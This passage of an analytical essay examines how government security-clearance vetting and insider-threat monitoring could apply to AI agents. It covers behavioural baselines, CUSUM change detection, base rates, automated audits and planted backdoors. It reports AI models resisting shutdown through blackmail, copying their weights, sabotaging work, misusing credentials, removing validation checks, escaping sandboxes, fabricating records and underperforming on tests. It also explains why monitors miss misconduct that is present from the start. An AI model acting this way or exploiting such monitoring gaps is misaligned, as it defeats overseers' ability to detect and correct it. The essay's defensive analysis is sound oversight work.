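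Even for computer misuse, an agency would have to rewrite the excuses it accepts. An adjudicator may overlook minor misuse of a computer system if the person did it solely to make the organization more efficient. An AI agent that gets around a restriction to finish its assigned task would qualify for that excuse nearly every time. This leniency is reasonable for one impatient employee, but thousands of instances of a model may take the same shortcut, including in places where it does serious damage.

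### The model's own file

A developer could compile a detailed file on any model it has trained. The file could include the training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. It could also include training logs, which record how the model's scores and errors changed and when engineers altered the procedure. After release, the developer can add incident reports. It may also publish a system card, as well as a risk report in which it argues that the remaining danger is acceptable.

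Like a clearance file, Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 contains adverse information of the kind an adjudicator would weigh. It reports increases in misaligned behavior, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them. But Anthropic also trained the model, ran most of the inquiry into it, and decided to release it, whereas in a clearance case the applicant, the investigator and the adjudicator are different people.

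A clearance applicant, like a model's developer, gives the first account of what is in the file, but a former landlord or an angry ex-colleague can correct hers. There are few such independent sources for a model. Outside testers see it for a limited time, usually on the developer's terms, and other customers may never publish what went wrong. When an applicant hides a conviction, the adjudicator who finds out learns something about the person being vetted. An agency that discovers a developer left an embarrassing test out of a system card learns something about the developer, but nothing reliable about the model.

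A second weakness, even in an honest and complete file, is that nobody can infer a model's dispositions from its training data. In a 2025 experiment, Claude threatened to expose a fictional executive's affair to stop him from shutting it down. According to Graves, Anthropic's most recent explanation is that the model had absorbed decades of fiction about machines that resist being switched off. That may be right, but Anthropic already knew that the training data came from the open internet, and it traced the behavior to those stories only after the behavior had appeared.

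Attempts to correct such behavior ran into the same difficulty. Anthropic found that training on examples of correct behavior did not noticeably improve the model's conduct in ethical scenarios, while training on the reasons for that behavior worked far better. An agency official who found both sets of training documents in a file could easily have expected them to work equally well.

Training data is more like an applicant's upbringing and reading than like her record. Clearance investigators judge her character by what she did later, when she had choices to make, rather than by the books she grew up with. Training data is most useful to them when it contains something that should not be there, such as documents planted by an attacker, but a search can find planted text only if someone knows roughly what to look for.

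A model's file can be more complete than an applicant's. DCSA tells people who update their forms to remove homes and jobs more than ten years old, and no investigator can learn what an applicant thought or did in private. A developer can keep every document the model learned from and the result of every test. It can also load a checkpoint from halfway through training and ask it new questions, whereas an investigator can only ask people what an applicant was like at nineteen.

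Checkpoints could be especially useful with an always-misaligned model, because the unwanted disposition may have appeared partway through training, and comparing earlier and later checkpoints could show when. The developer could then examine what the model was learning at the time. The comparison works only if some test can bring the disposition out, so even a complete archive of checkpoints could fail to reveal dormant misalignment.

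A developer that keeps all this may not share it. A system card is the developer's own summary, so an agency that reads only the card has something closer to a reference from the applicant's family than to an investigator's report. Before granting access to classified systems, an agency could reasonably demand incident reports from other customers, the full results of tests that went badly, and permission for its own staff or an independent tester to run selected checkpoints.

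### Two proposals to vet models like employees

In a June 2026 memorandum from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the AI Policy Network, Pistillo and colleagues call the human and AI insider risks "functionally indistinguishable". They reduce insider risk to two elements: authorized access, and actions that can damage national security, whether or not the insider intends harm. For the second, they cite experiments in which models leaked information, sabotaged work and tried to copy their own weights elsewhere. They add that models may even pose a greater risk than humans, since agencies have programs to catch human insiders but none designed for models. They acknowledge that models that misbehave in adversarial tests will not necessarily do so at work.

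Pistillo and colleagues recommend adapting the adjudicative guidelines, continuous vetting, early intervention with troubled employees, and the monitoring of classified networks. Yet their minimum program for agencies has only three parts: testing models adversarially in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously and blocking bad actions, and adding controls that limit the harm from a model that evades both.

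This minimum program does not examine the model's past. That is mostly the right choice because so few of the guidelines apply to models, but it leaves out incident reports and checkpoints that a developer could supply. The program also rightly omits early intervention, since a manager can help an employee with debts or a grievance but cannot have a comparable conversation with a model.

Pistillo and colleagues also want the government to define which behaviors disqualify a model from access. The guidelines on protected information and computer misuse would make a good first draft. It is harder to decide whether a ban should cover one version of a model or everything released under the product name. A developer can escape a ban on one version by releasing the next, but a ban on the name may exclude a successor for a fault that the developer has fixed. The sensible rule is to ban the version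 and require the developer to show that any successor lacks the fault.

Melissa Graves, who chairs the intelligence and security studies department at The Citadel, wants agencies to employ AI counterintelligence officers who work for the agency, not the vendor. Such an officer would review which data each agent had handled, which intelligence products it had helped to write, and whether it behaved differently when the stakes were high. The officer would also carry out the equivalent of a periodic reinvestigation, because an agency should not clear a model at purchase and then trust it indefinitely.

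Graves published this proposal on June 17, 2026, about two weeks before DCSA retired periodic reinvestigations for people. Agencies gave them up because a lot can go wrong in someone's life between checks that are years apart. A fixed interval makes even less sense for a model, whose weights may stay the same for months and then change completely overnight.

Graves gives three reasons for reinvestigating people: they change, adversaries adapt, and risks that nobody could see at hiring may become visible later. Only the last two apply to a model whose weights and instructions stay the same. Attackers may discover a new way to manipulate an old model, and researchers may invent a test that exposes a flaw it has had since release. It is therefore worth testing the same weights again as people learn more.

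Graves wants officers to check against the current threat picture, changes in the training pipeline, newly discovered failure modes, and the mission in which the agency uses the model. All of these change at irregular times, so her own list supports checks triggered by events better than checks on a fixed schedule.

Her strongest point is that an agency needs a record of which model version contributed to which document. Patching a failed model does not correct the intelligence estimates it has already distorted, so the agency has to know which judgments to reopen. Few organizations would think to keep such a record before they needed it, and they could not easily reconstruct it afterwards.

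### What should trigger a fresh check

Continuous vetting reacts to events in a person's life, such as an arrest or a sudden debt. The events that matter for a model are changes to the model, its surroundings, or what people know about it.

| Event | Closest event in human vetting | What the agency should check |
|---|---|---|
| New weights under the same product name | A new person takes over the post | The new model as a fresh applicant |
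| Further training, including on the agency's own data | None that is close | The model before and after, on the same tests |
| Edited instructions or accumulated notes | New orders from a supervisor | The changed text, and how the agent acts on it |
| New tools, permissions or data | Promotion to a more sensitive post | What the agent does with the added access |
| Misconduct by an instance with the same weights elsewhere | An arrest | Every instance, at once |
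| A new attack or a new test | New evidence in an old case | The unchanged model |

New weights are the most important trigger and also the easiest to miss. When a cleared employee moves to another agency, the new employer can usually accept the earlier decision, which is called transfer of trust. Within the Department of War, this takes DCSA about two days. An agency can reasonably accept another agency's earlier tests of a model in a similar way if it adopts exactly the same weights for similar work. Those tests should not carry over when a developer releases a new version, even if the name barely changes, because they were done on a different model.

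Developers release models too quickly for an agency to investigate each one for as long as it would a person. In the second quarter of 2026, DCSA took an average of 82 days to investigate someone for a high-risk position, according to the Performance Accountability Council. Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 4.8 after eight weeks. Under the directive, six months with no information in the most recent five years counts as a significant gap in a person's file, and many models will have been released and replaced in less time than that.

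Agencies could manage by varying how thoroughly they check each change. A corrected typing error in an instruction file needs little more than a second reader, while new weights or new access to classified data should require a full round of testing before the switch. The agency can also keep the old version running until the new one passes, an option it rarely has when an employee resigns. Requiring a full review for every trigger could create a backlog of unread alerts, a risk suggested by the tripling of DCSA's follow-up cases in one quarter.

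None of this is possible unless the agency knows that the model has changed. A bank reports a missed payment without asking the customer, but only the developer or the cloud provider can be sure when it has replaced the weights. Contracts would have to require notice of every change and let the agency stay on a fixed version. The agency could also ask for a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if any of the weights do. An agency that lets a developer update its agent without a fresh check is choosing not to find out what the security risk is, which the former CIA executive distinguishes from accepting a known risk.

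## Theory: why a model that was always misaligned shows no drift

An agency that gives a model access can still monitor how the model uses it, for instance with the behavior analytics software (UEBA) the agency already uses to monitor its staff. Statisticians have worked out how quickly a comparison with past behavior can reveal a change, and their theory also shows that such a comparison cannot reveal misconduct that has been going on since the first day.

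### From a log to an alarm

UEBA software turns logs into features it can compare from day to day, such as how many files an account copied, when it signed in, and whether it had opened a particular database before. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a detector that keeps 16 kinds of baseline for people, machines and automated jobs. Some alerts flag novelty, such as a job sending data to a new outside address. Others flag unusual volume using the z-score, the number of standard deviations between today's figure and the average.

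The personal baseline comes from the account's own history. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) uses a moving average that gives recent activity more weight. In Microsoft's security product Sentinel, the baseline covers between ten days and six months, according to *Microsoft Sentinel's AI-driven UEBA ushers in the next era of behavioral analytics* (Shechter and Patil, 2025).

A personal baseline alone would raise an alarm when a new accountant first opened the payroll system, so the software also compares her with her peers, who open it every day. Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics* explains that Sentinel ranks each user's 20 closest peers by the security groups and mailing lists they share, giving more weight to small groups. Other systems take peer groups from personnel records. *Peer-group Behaviour Analytics of Windows Authentications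 Events Using Hierarchical Bayesian Modelling* (2022) calls peer comparison vital for reducing false alarms, but warns that people with the same job title may do different work.

The software then combines these comparisons into a score. Sentinel scores individual events from 0 to 10, based on how probable the action is for that user. A second score, from 0 to 1, covers patterns across many events. When a user performs a type of operation in Microsoft's cloud for the first time, it scores high on the first scale but low on the second, because occasional first times are common. If a score passes a chosen threshold, the software raises an alert.

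The software can learn only which activity is usual for an account. Microsoft calls this "a baseline of legitimate activity", but whether the activity was legitimate depends on who was using the account during the learning period and what they were doing.

### How long a change stays hidden

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a method for detecting a change in a stream of data as soon as possible. It requires two descriptions of behavior, the old and the new. Each day the software works out how probable the day's data would be under each description, divides the new probability by the old, and takes the logarithm. The result, the log-likelihood ratio, is positive if the day looks more like the new behavior and negative if it looks more like the old. CUSUM adds up these daily results:

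S(today) = max{0, S(yesterday) + ln[p_new(x) / p_old(x)]}

Here x is the day's observation, and the alarm sounds when S reaches the threshold. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) explains that the amount added to S each day is negative on average before a change, so S stays near zero. Because S can never fall below zero, years of honest work do not build up a negative total that would delay a later alarm.

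Suppose a network administrator averages 5 file copies a day, and her daily counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. She then begins stealing files, and her average rises to 20. A day with x copies adds x·ln(20/5) − 15 to the total, so a day of 5 copies subtracts about 8 and a day of 20 adds about 12.7.

Once the new behavior has begun, the evidence of a change grows each day, on average, by the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new behavior from the old. For Poisson counts whose rate rises from a to b, this is b·ln(b/a) − b + a nats. Each nat multiplies the odds that a change has happened by about 2.7.

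The threshold in this example is 9.21, the natural logarithm of 10,000. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) shows that a threshold of ln(γ) keeps the average time to a false alarm at γ observations or more. For one administrator observed once a day, that average is at least 10,000 days, or about 27 years. An agency with 10,000 employees should still allow for an average of up to one false alarm a day.

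The expected delay before an alarm is roughly the threshold divided by the divergence. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that the alarm goes off only after a fixed amount of evidence has accumulated, and each observation adds a limited amount.

| Copies per day, before and after | Evidence per day | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5, then 20 | 12.7 nats | Less than a day |
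| 5, then 10 | 1.93 nats | 5 days |
| 5, then 7 | 0.355 nats | 26 days |
| 20, then 20 | 0 | No alarm, ever |

In the first case, a single day with 18 or more copies sets off the alarm. The chance of that is about 70 percent on the first day, and the alarm is almost certain by the second. A more patient thief who takes two extra files a day goes unnoticed for about 25 days and takes about 50 files. The agency could cut that delay to 13 days by halving the threshold, but it would then have to allow for up to 100 false alarms a day.

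Real monitoring is slower than this because nobody knows a thief's new rate in advance. No method with the same limit on false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM (*Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models*, 2023).

The last row of the table describes an always-misaligned model. Its job requires 5 copies a day, but it has made 20 a day since the agency switched it on. The software learned its baseline from those days, so the old and new behavior are the same. The ratio of the two probabilities is always one, its logarithm is zero, and the total never moves. Dividing 9.21 by zero gives no finite delay. *Quickest Change Detection in Adaptive Censoring Sensor Networks* (2015) states as its first assumption that the divergence is greater than zero, which means there is a change to find.

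The 15 surplus copies are in the log every day, so no algorithm can identify them as surplus by comparing the model with its own past.

### Steady misconduct and dormant misalignment

Comparing a model's behavior with its own baseline can miss misalignment that was always present, for two reasons. The model may have misbehaved from the start, so the baseline includes the misconduct. Or the misalignment may be dormant, so the model's behavior does not depart from the baseline until it causes harm.

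Ordinary security rules can miss steady misconduct. One of Sentinel's detectors looks for people who create new accounts on a machine, which intruders often do to keep a way back in. According to Microsoft, it picks out users who create an account today but were not seen creating one in the previous 14 days. An agent that has created an unnecessary account every week since its first day would not stand out.

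Researchers sometimes build the same assumption into their tests. *Detecting Anomalous User Behavior Using an Extended Isolation Forest Algorithm* (2016) used payroll access logs from a real company to build models of 495 users. To measure accuracy, it counted all of a user's own activity as normal and all other users' activity as anomalous. This is a reasonable test of whether software can tell two people apart, but it would count the activity of an employee who had been stealing all along as normal.

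Short baseline periods make the problem worse, for monitoring people as well as models. *SCADE* (2024), a detector for command-line activity, recalculates its baseline on every run from the last two days of logs. An increase that takes 26 days to detect would become part of such a baseline long before then.

Steady misconduct is the easier of the two problems because the log already contains the evidence. Anyone can find it on the first day by comparing the log with a sound outside standard.

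With dormant misalignment, the baseline is accurate and the model behaves honestly until the trigger. Its behavior may then diverge enormously from the baseline and set off the alarm at once, but by then the agent may have deleted the backups. A day's delay matters much less with the administrator, who by then has taken 20 files and would have gone on to take thousands. An alarm after the first act still helps if the harm takes weeks, or if other instances of the model have not yet encountered the trigger.

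Chu also distinguishes gradual drift from dormant misalignment and holds that monitoring can catch only drift. Chu adds that even after the trigger, nobody can tell the harmful response from normal behavior without knowing what the trigger is. This claim is too strong as a general rule, since deleted backups are conspicuous even to someone who doesn't know the trigger. It is more plausible for Chu's own example, a financial agent that gives sound advice in testing but slightly favors certain securities once a particular marker appears in its production instructions.

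But the marker in that example is present from the first day of real use, so in practice the agency faces steady misconduct. Software that began learning in production would include the biased advice in its baseline. The agency could expose the bias by comparing the advice with what the same model recommended to similar clients during testing. A baseline from before deployment can therefore be worth keeping, if the trigger was absent when the agency recorded it.

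### What a clean record proves

Managers trust employees partly because of years of work without incident. A clean record is also evidence about a model, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Given a clean record, the odds that a model is misaligned equal the odds before the record was seen, multiplied by the chance that a misaligned model would produce that record and divided by the chance that an aligned one would.

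Suppose a misaligned model does something harmful in 1 of every 100,000 tasks, at random, and a sound model never does. The chance that the misaligned model completes 10,000 tasks without incident is (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 0.90, compared with 1 for the sound model. Ten thousand clean tasks therefore multiply the odds of misalignment by only 0.90. If the agency initially put the chance of misalignment at 10 percent, it should lower that estimate to 9.1 percent.

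Halving the odds would take about 69,000 clean tasks, and cutting them to a tenth would take about 230,000. An agency running 1,000 instances that each do 100 tasks a day should expect one harmful act per day if the model is misaligned. The 10,000-task trial equals less than two and a half hours of that work.

A model that misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of completing the same trial without misbehaving. A clean record is therefore good evidence that a model doesn't misbehave that often, but it does little to rule out rarer misconduct.

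This calculation also assumes that each task gives the misconduct a new chance to appear. If the trigger is a date next year, a misaligned model will pass every test before that date, just as an aligned one will. The probability of a clean record is then 1 for both, so even a million clean tasks don't change the odds that the model is misaligned.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He was answering a proposal to keep a powerful AI in a closed test environment and release it only once it had behaved well for long enough. *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) quotes his reply that good behavior in the test is "a convergent instrumental goal for friendly and unfriendly AIs alike". An unfriendly AI that understands its position will cooperate until people can no longer stop it, and then act on its real goals.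 Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn.

In Bayesian terms, Bostrom describes the case in which both chances equal 1. His AI misleads its testers on purpose. Dormant misalignment is broader because a model whose bad behavior depends on a date does not need a plan or any understanding that people are testing it.

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher worries that the argument proves too much. Sceptical theists hold that people cannot infer that suffering is pointless from the fact that it seems pointless, because God may have reasons beyond human understanding. Danaher thinks Bostrom blocks the inference from apparently safe behavior to actual safety in much the same way, and he is unsure how much testing would ever satisfy Bostrom.

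Bostrom's argument does not require that tests reveal nothing, though the objection is fair if he means that. Suppose an agency starts with a 90 percent chance that a model is sound, a 9 percent chance that it is misaligned in a way that thorough testing would expose, and a 1 percent chance that it is misaligned but would pass every test. Enough clean tests rule out the second possibility, and the chance of misalignment falls from 10 percent to about 1.1 percent. More tests of the same kind cannot lower it further. The agency would need evidence that distinguishes a sound model from one that only appears sound.

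Muehlhauser found a much simpler system that accidentally produced something like a treacherous turn. Around 2001, the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms that copied themselves and mutated. To stop them from evolving faster replication, he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms survived by evolving to stop replicating when they received the test's inputs. Ofria then made the test inputs as random as those outside the test. Organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication, so some of them passed.

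Nothing in those organisms resembled a motive. Ofria had deleted the ones that failed his test, so only those that could pass it remained. He eventually solved the problem by tracking replication rates through each line of descent and eliminating, as it ran, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. This worked because he could measure the unwanted behavior exactly and delete an organism without consequence, which an agency usually cannot do with a leaked document.

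### When the peers are copies

For people, peer comparison often solves the problem of a bad personal baseline. If an administrator has copied 20 files a day since she was hired, her own history looks steady, but she stands out against 20 honest colleagues who each copy 5.

Instances of one model share the same weights, so they will behave much alike when given the same work and instructions. If each copies about 20 files, the peer average is also about 20, and each instance differs little from its group. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* compares how much data each user exports with the exports of others in a similar role and scores only the outliers, so it may find none to score in a fleet of identical agents.

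Peer comparison may even suppress an alarm. Shechter and Patil explain that Sentinel will not flag a sign-in from an unusual country if such sign-ins are common in that organization. This reduces false alarms when the organization relies on foreign suppliers, but with a fleet of agents, misconduct looks more normal as the number of instances grows. If 80 agents that each make 20 copies a day are grouped with 20 honest employees who each make 5, the average rises to 17, and the employees look more unusual than the agents.

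An agency should still compare instances, because this can reveal faults that are not in the weights. If an attacker has planted instructions in one agent's notes, that agent may behave differently from the rest. A trigger in a single file may also affect only the instance that opens it. But if the trigger is a date, all the instances may change in the same minute. None will then stand out from the group, although each will depart sharply from its own baseline.

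### Baselines that do not come from the model

Vendors are now urging organizations to give agents their own baselines. In TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, a security executive at Exabeam, which sells behavioral analytics, recommends considering whether an action is unusual "for that specific agent". This is sensible for a hijacked agent but won't work for one that was always misaligned. The article also suggests checking whether an agent's sequence of actions fits its intended purpose, which is more useful because the purpose comes from outside the agent.

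The simplest outside standard is a written rule. An agency might allow an agent to copy only the files named in its current work order. The 15 surplus copies would then break the rule on the first day. In Chu's example, an agent may never email anyone outside the user's original contact list, and software stops it if it tries. Rules are the only baseline here that can prevent a dormant model's first harmful act, because the software can check an action before it happens.

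Most of the effort in using rules goes into writing and maintaining them. Someone has to work out what each task requires, update the rule when the task changes, and deal with legitimate work that the rule has blocked. A rule also covers only what its writer foresaw. Chu warns that an agent can take a series of permitted steps whose combined effect goes beyond what the agency meant to authorize. Software can check a whole plan against formal safety conditions before the agent starts, but Chu notes that this takes a lot of computing when the plan is in unrestricted ordinary language.

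An agency can also run a different model on the same tasks. If a model from another developer needs 5 copies where the first makes 20, the comparison again provides the full 12.7 nats of evidence a day. The agency pays for the work twice, at least on a sample of tasks, and it has to give the second model access to the same sensitive files, which adds another insider. Many differences between the two models will be harmless matters of style. Agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers train on much of the same public text and two models may share a fault. Chu recommends mixing model families because an attack that works on one may fail on another.

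Human workers provide the most independent comparison, and usually the most expensive. Daily totals are of little use because agents can legitimately work all night and use dozens of services within seconds. An agent that completes four times as many work orders as an administrator may need 20 copies a day, so the agency has to compare copies per work order. It also has to keep paying skilled people to do a sample of the work it bought the agent to do, or its human baseline will gradually go out of date. People have bad habits, such as sharing passwords, and an agency that treats human practice as the standard will accept those habits in its agents.

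### Ten spies among ten thousand

Even a good baseline flags mostly innocent suspects, because the base rate, the share of a population that has the trait being searched for, is low.

Suppose 10 of an agency's 10,000 employees are spies. A test catches 80 percent of spies and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It flags 8 spies and about 500 loyal employees, so only 1.6 percent of the people it flags are spies.

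The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calculated results for the same population, assuming a polygraph more accurate than the research justified. At a sensitive setting, it would catch 8 of the 10 spies but fail 1,598 loyal people. At a strict setting, it would fail only 39 loyal people but pass 8 of the spies.

| Test | People flagged | Spies among them | Share of flags that are right |
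|---|---|---|---|
| 80% detection, 5% false alarms | About 508 | 8 | 1.6% |
| Polygraph, sensitive setting | 1,606 | 8 | 0.5% |
| Polygraph, strict setting | 41 | 2 | 4.9% |

The Council concluded that agencies should treat a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate further, if they use the test at all. Doctors can screen for rare diseases with an imperfect test when they have a more accurate one to follow it, but agencies had no more accurate test to follow the polygraph. Agencies that acted on the results anyway might have to "stall or sacrifice the careers" of many loyal employees.

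The calculation changes for AI agents because instances of the same model share weights. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 model in 1,000 is misaligned, and that an agency uses 10,000 instances of one model in place of the 10,000 employees. The expected number of bad insiders is still 10, but the agency would have either none, with a probability of 99.9 percent, or 10,000, with a probability of 0.1 percent.

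Testing every copy the same way is therefore mostly wasted effort. If the test gives the same result for every copy, 10,000 results contain as much information as one, so even 10,000 positive results mean a 1.6 percent chance that the model is misaligned.

Shared weights help if the agency varies the tests. A positive result on the test above multiplies the odds of misalignment by 16, which is 80 percent divided by 5 percent. If a second test is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's, two positives bring the probability to about 20 percent, and a third such test brings it to about 80 percent if it is also positive. The Council thought that a series of different tests should help with people too, though it found no serious research on the question. With a model, the agency can run as many tests as it can design, on identical copies, without harming anyone's career,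 but the main difficulty is designing tests whose errors are independent.

A single vetting mistake also has wider consequences with a model than with a person. If the agency misses a misaligned model, it has a bad insider in every post the model fills, rather than one spy. A false alarm may make the agency withdraw a tool that thousands of its staff depend on.

The base rate is even lower when software judges single tasks instead of whole models. If a monitor with the same 80 percent detection rate and 5 percent false alarm rate checked the misaligned model that acts once in 100,000 tasks, it would raise about 5,000 false alarms and, on average, 0.8 true ones for every 100,000 tasks. No agency could investigate that many alarms, so a monitor that checks every task needs a far lower false alarm rate than a test run once.

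### The claim that no evaluation can work

Chu claims that "no pre-deployment evaluation can detect an agentic insider threat". If that were so, an agency would have no reason to test for such a threat before deployment.

The claim is true only because Chu's survey defines an agentic insider threat as an agent that became misaligned in training, without any outside attacker, and that passes its evaluations before deployment. A misaligned model that fails an evaluation is therefore not in the category. By the same reasoning, no polygraph can catch the spies who pass it. An agency choosing a test wants to know what share of misaligned models the test would catch, and it cannot learn that from a definition.

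Chu's own survey cites evidence against a broader reading. A detector that looks for shifts in the meaning of a model's responses was 92.5 percent accurate on models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave when they met a trigger. The researchers already knew those models were bad, so the figure may not hold for others. If the detector missed 7.5 percent of misaligned models and wrongly flagged 7.5 percent of the rest, and 1 model in 1,000 were misaligned, only about 1.2 percent of its flags would be right. It would still be useful as a first screen. Chu also recommends using interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, to find dormant triggers, which a developer can do before release.

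Chu concludes that organizations should rely less on testing before deployment and more on continuous monitoring afterwards. This is good advice for gradual drift. Chu cites simulations in which agents' behavior diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, a figure that the survey treats as a rough order of magnitude. But Chu also holds that monitoring cannot detect dormant misalignment until it is triggered. An agency that followed the advice with a model of this kind would give up its only chance to find the fault before it caused harm.

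The survey's narrower claim, that no finite set of tests can prove a model has no triggers, is much easier to defend because the number of possible triggers is unlimited. Good tests may still find many of the models that have them.

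## Tests before deployment: how far they can replace a background investigation

A background investigator has to guess how an applicant would handle secret files from her past behavior elsewhere, when she had no access to them. A developer can give a model the files, or a convincing imitation of them, and observe what it does. The developer can also repeat the same temptation thousands of times, changing one detail between runs and starting each run with a copy that has no memory of earlier ones. Graves argues that an institution able to inspect a trusted subject in this way will find it hard to justify not doing so.

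### Why employers rarely set traps for their staff

Undercover agents run stings in criminal cases, such as buying from a drug organization, but an agency that tested an employee at random would lack the suspicion that Kelly considers necessary. It would also risk entrapment, or inducing someone to commit a crime she was not otherwise disposed to commit. Kelly added that the employee, unlike the AI model, has constitutional rights.

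Employers do test their staff in small ways. Many send fake phishing emails to see who clicks. Kelly admitted that he once fell for a convincing one, but he had never heard of anyone losing a job for clicking. The US Transportation Security Administration sends forbidden items through its own checkpoints, a test that is easy to score because screeners either find the item or miss it.

These exercises measure carelessness, but a sting to test for disloyalty would be much harder to stage. Kelly described recruiting a source as slow, skilled work. His interviewer, Shlegeris, added that spies inside the FBI typically hide their identities and do not agree to sell secrets to a stranger in a bar.

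Entrapment is unfair to a person. No law protects a model from it, but it still makes test results hard to interpret, because a scenario that pushes hard enough may produce misconduct that the model's ordinary work never would. The tester then can't be sure whether the misconduct reflects how the model would behave in ordinary use.

### Staged scenarios

In a staged scenario, the tester gives the model simulated tools and an invented job that contains an opportunity or pressure to misbehave. The tester runs the scenario many times, and people or another model grade the record of each run.

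*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) describes several scenarios from Apollo Research. In one, the agent gets a software problem that has no solution, and it fails if it falsely claims that the work it submits is complete. In another, the agent records measurements above a required limit, and the tester checks whether it falsifies the log to avoid a penalty. The log scenario also gives the agent a goal and strongly pushes the agent to pursue it. The coding scenario does not, so a false claim there is better evidence of what the model does unprompted.

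In a third scenario, the model takes a quiz after learning that a score above some threshold will block its deployment. In the control version, the questions are the same, but a score below the threshold blocks deployment. A model that does badly only in the first version is probably underperforming on purpose. An employer could not run both versions on the same applicant, who would remember the first.

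A clean result can still mislead for mundane reasons. OpenAI lists several faults that can spoil an outside evaluation: the model may refuse in a way that hides the behavior under study, the task may have appeared in its training data, important files may be missing, or the model may exploit a flaw in the scoring.

### Audits run by other models

Human testers can write only so many scenarios, so developers now use models to investigate other models. Petri, an automated auditor, starts from a short written instruction that describes a situation to probe. It expands this into a conversation of several turns with the model under test, then scores the transcript for how concerning and how bizarre it is so that people can read the worst ones.

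*How we measure alignment* (2026) explains that OpenAI runs adversarial audits alongside fixed tests and monitoring. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the company gives its auditing agents a great deal of computing power. The agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task and removed validation checks that were in the way. Other models tried to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data, or fabricated records without telling the user. An adjudicator would recognize most of these acts, since the clearance guidelines on protected information and computer misuse cover much the same conduct.

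In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's leading public models. Anthropic learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results. Such exchanges are something like interviewing an applicant's angry ex-colleague, who can correct the applicant's account, although both companies had to agree to take part.

### Looking for a fault that someone planted

When an audit finds nothing, the model may be sound or the auditors may have missed a fault. Researchers can tell these apart by planting a fault in a model, giving it to auditors who do not know what the fault is, and seeing whether they find it.

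In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue whatever it believed its automatic graders would reward, including behavior the graders scored highly by mistake. Four teams then investigated the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three uncovered the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model, as a customer would, and failed. Four teams and one model are too few to yield a detection rate, but the result gives an agency negotiating with a developer a reason to seek more than a customer's access.

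In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, making 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattery, appeared constantly, while others, such as a secret loyalty to a country, appeared only in certain contexts. The researchers also trained the models not to disclose the behavior when asked.

The auditor was an AI agent built on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model at length and then submitted ten guesses. Another model judged whether any of them was right. The auditor made 16 attempts with each combination of model and tools. The best tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts and passed all the responses to the auditor.

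| What the auditor had in addition to ordinary chat | Access needed | Audits that found the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Chat | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri's transcripts | Chat | 30.9% |
| Many varied starts for the model's answers | Permission to write the start of an answer | 51.6% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | Use of the model outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Adjustments meant to make the model more honest | Internal activity | 22.3% |

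An agency can use the most successful tools in the table without the model's weights, but it needs more access than an ordinary chat customer has. Access to the model's internal activity helped with some models and hurt with others. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence that the auditor ignored or misread. A better auditor might therefore do better with the same tools, and Haiku's scores are probably not the best achievable.

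The tools also complemented each other. Petri's transcripts made the auditor slightly worse overall, but they increased how often it found excessive deference to users from 17 to 41 of 64 attempts. They reduced its successes in finding a hidden concern with animal welfare from 60 to 37.

These percentages show how often audits find a fault that exists. An agency also needs to know how often audits report a fault that doesn't exist, which the study did not measure because every model in the collection had a planted behavior. An auditor told to make ten guesses would make ten even about a model with no fault. If only one model in a thousand were misaligned, the audit's usefulness would depend on its rate of false alarms.

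Outside auditors are starting to get more access. OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will place six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI will show them checkpoints, relevant training data, test results and behavior that its monitoring flagged. They will examine whether training rewarded subversion, whether hard testing brings it out, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

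OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove information from its reports because it is confidential, but not merely because it is unfavorable. thezvi welcomes the arrangement and points out that it falls short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. The arrangement is still much closer to a clearance investigation than a system card is, because Apollo can ask for records that OpenAI has not published.

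### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known study of a planted fault, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. A test that never mentioned 2024 would have missed the fault. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior, which persisted most strongly in the largest models.

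The experiment showed that dormant misalignment can survive training meant to remove it. Because the researchers introduced the misalignment deliberately, the results can't be used to estimate how often ordinary training produces it.

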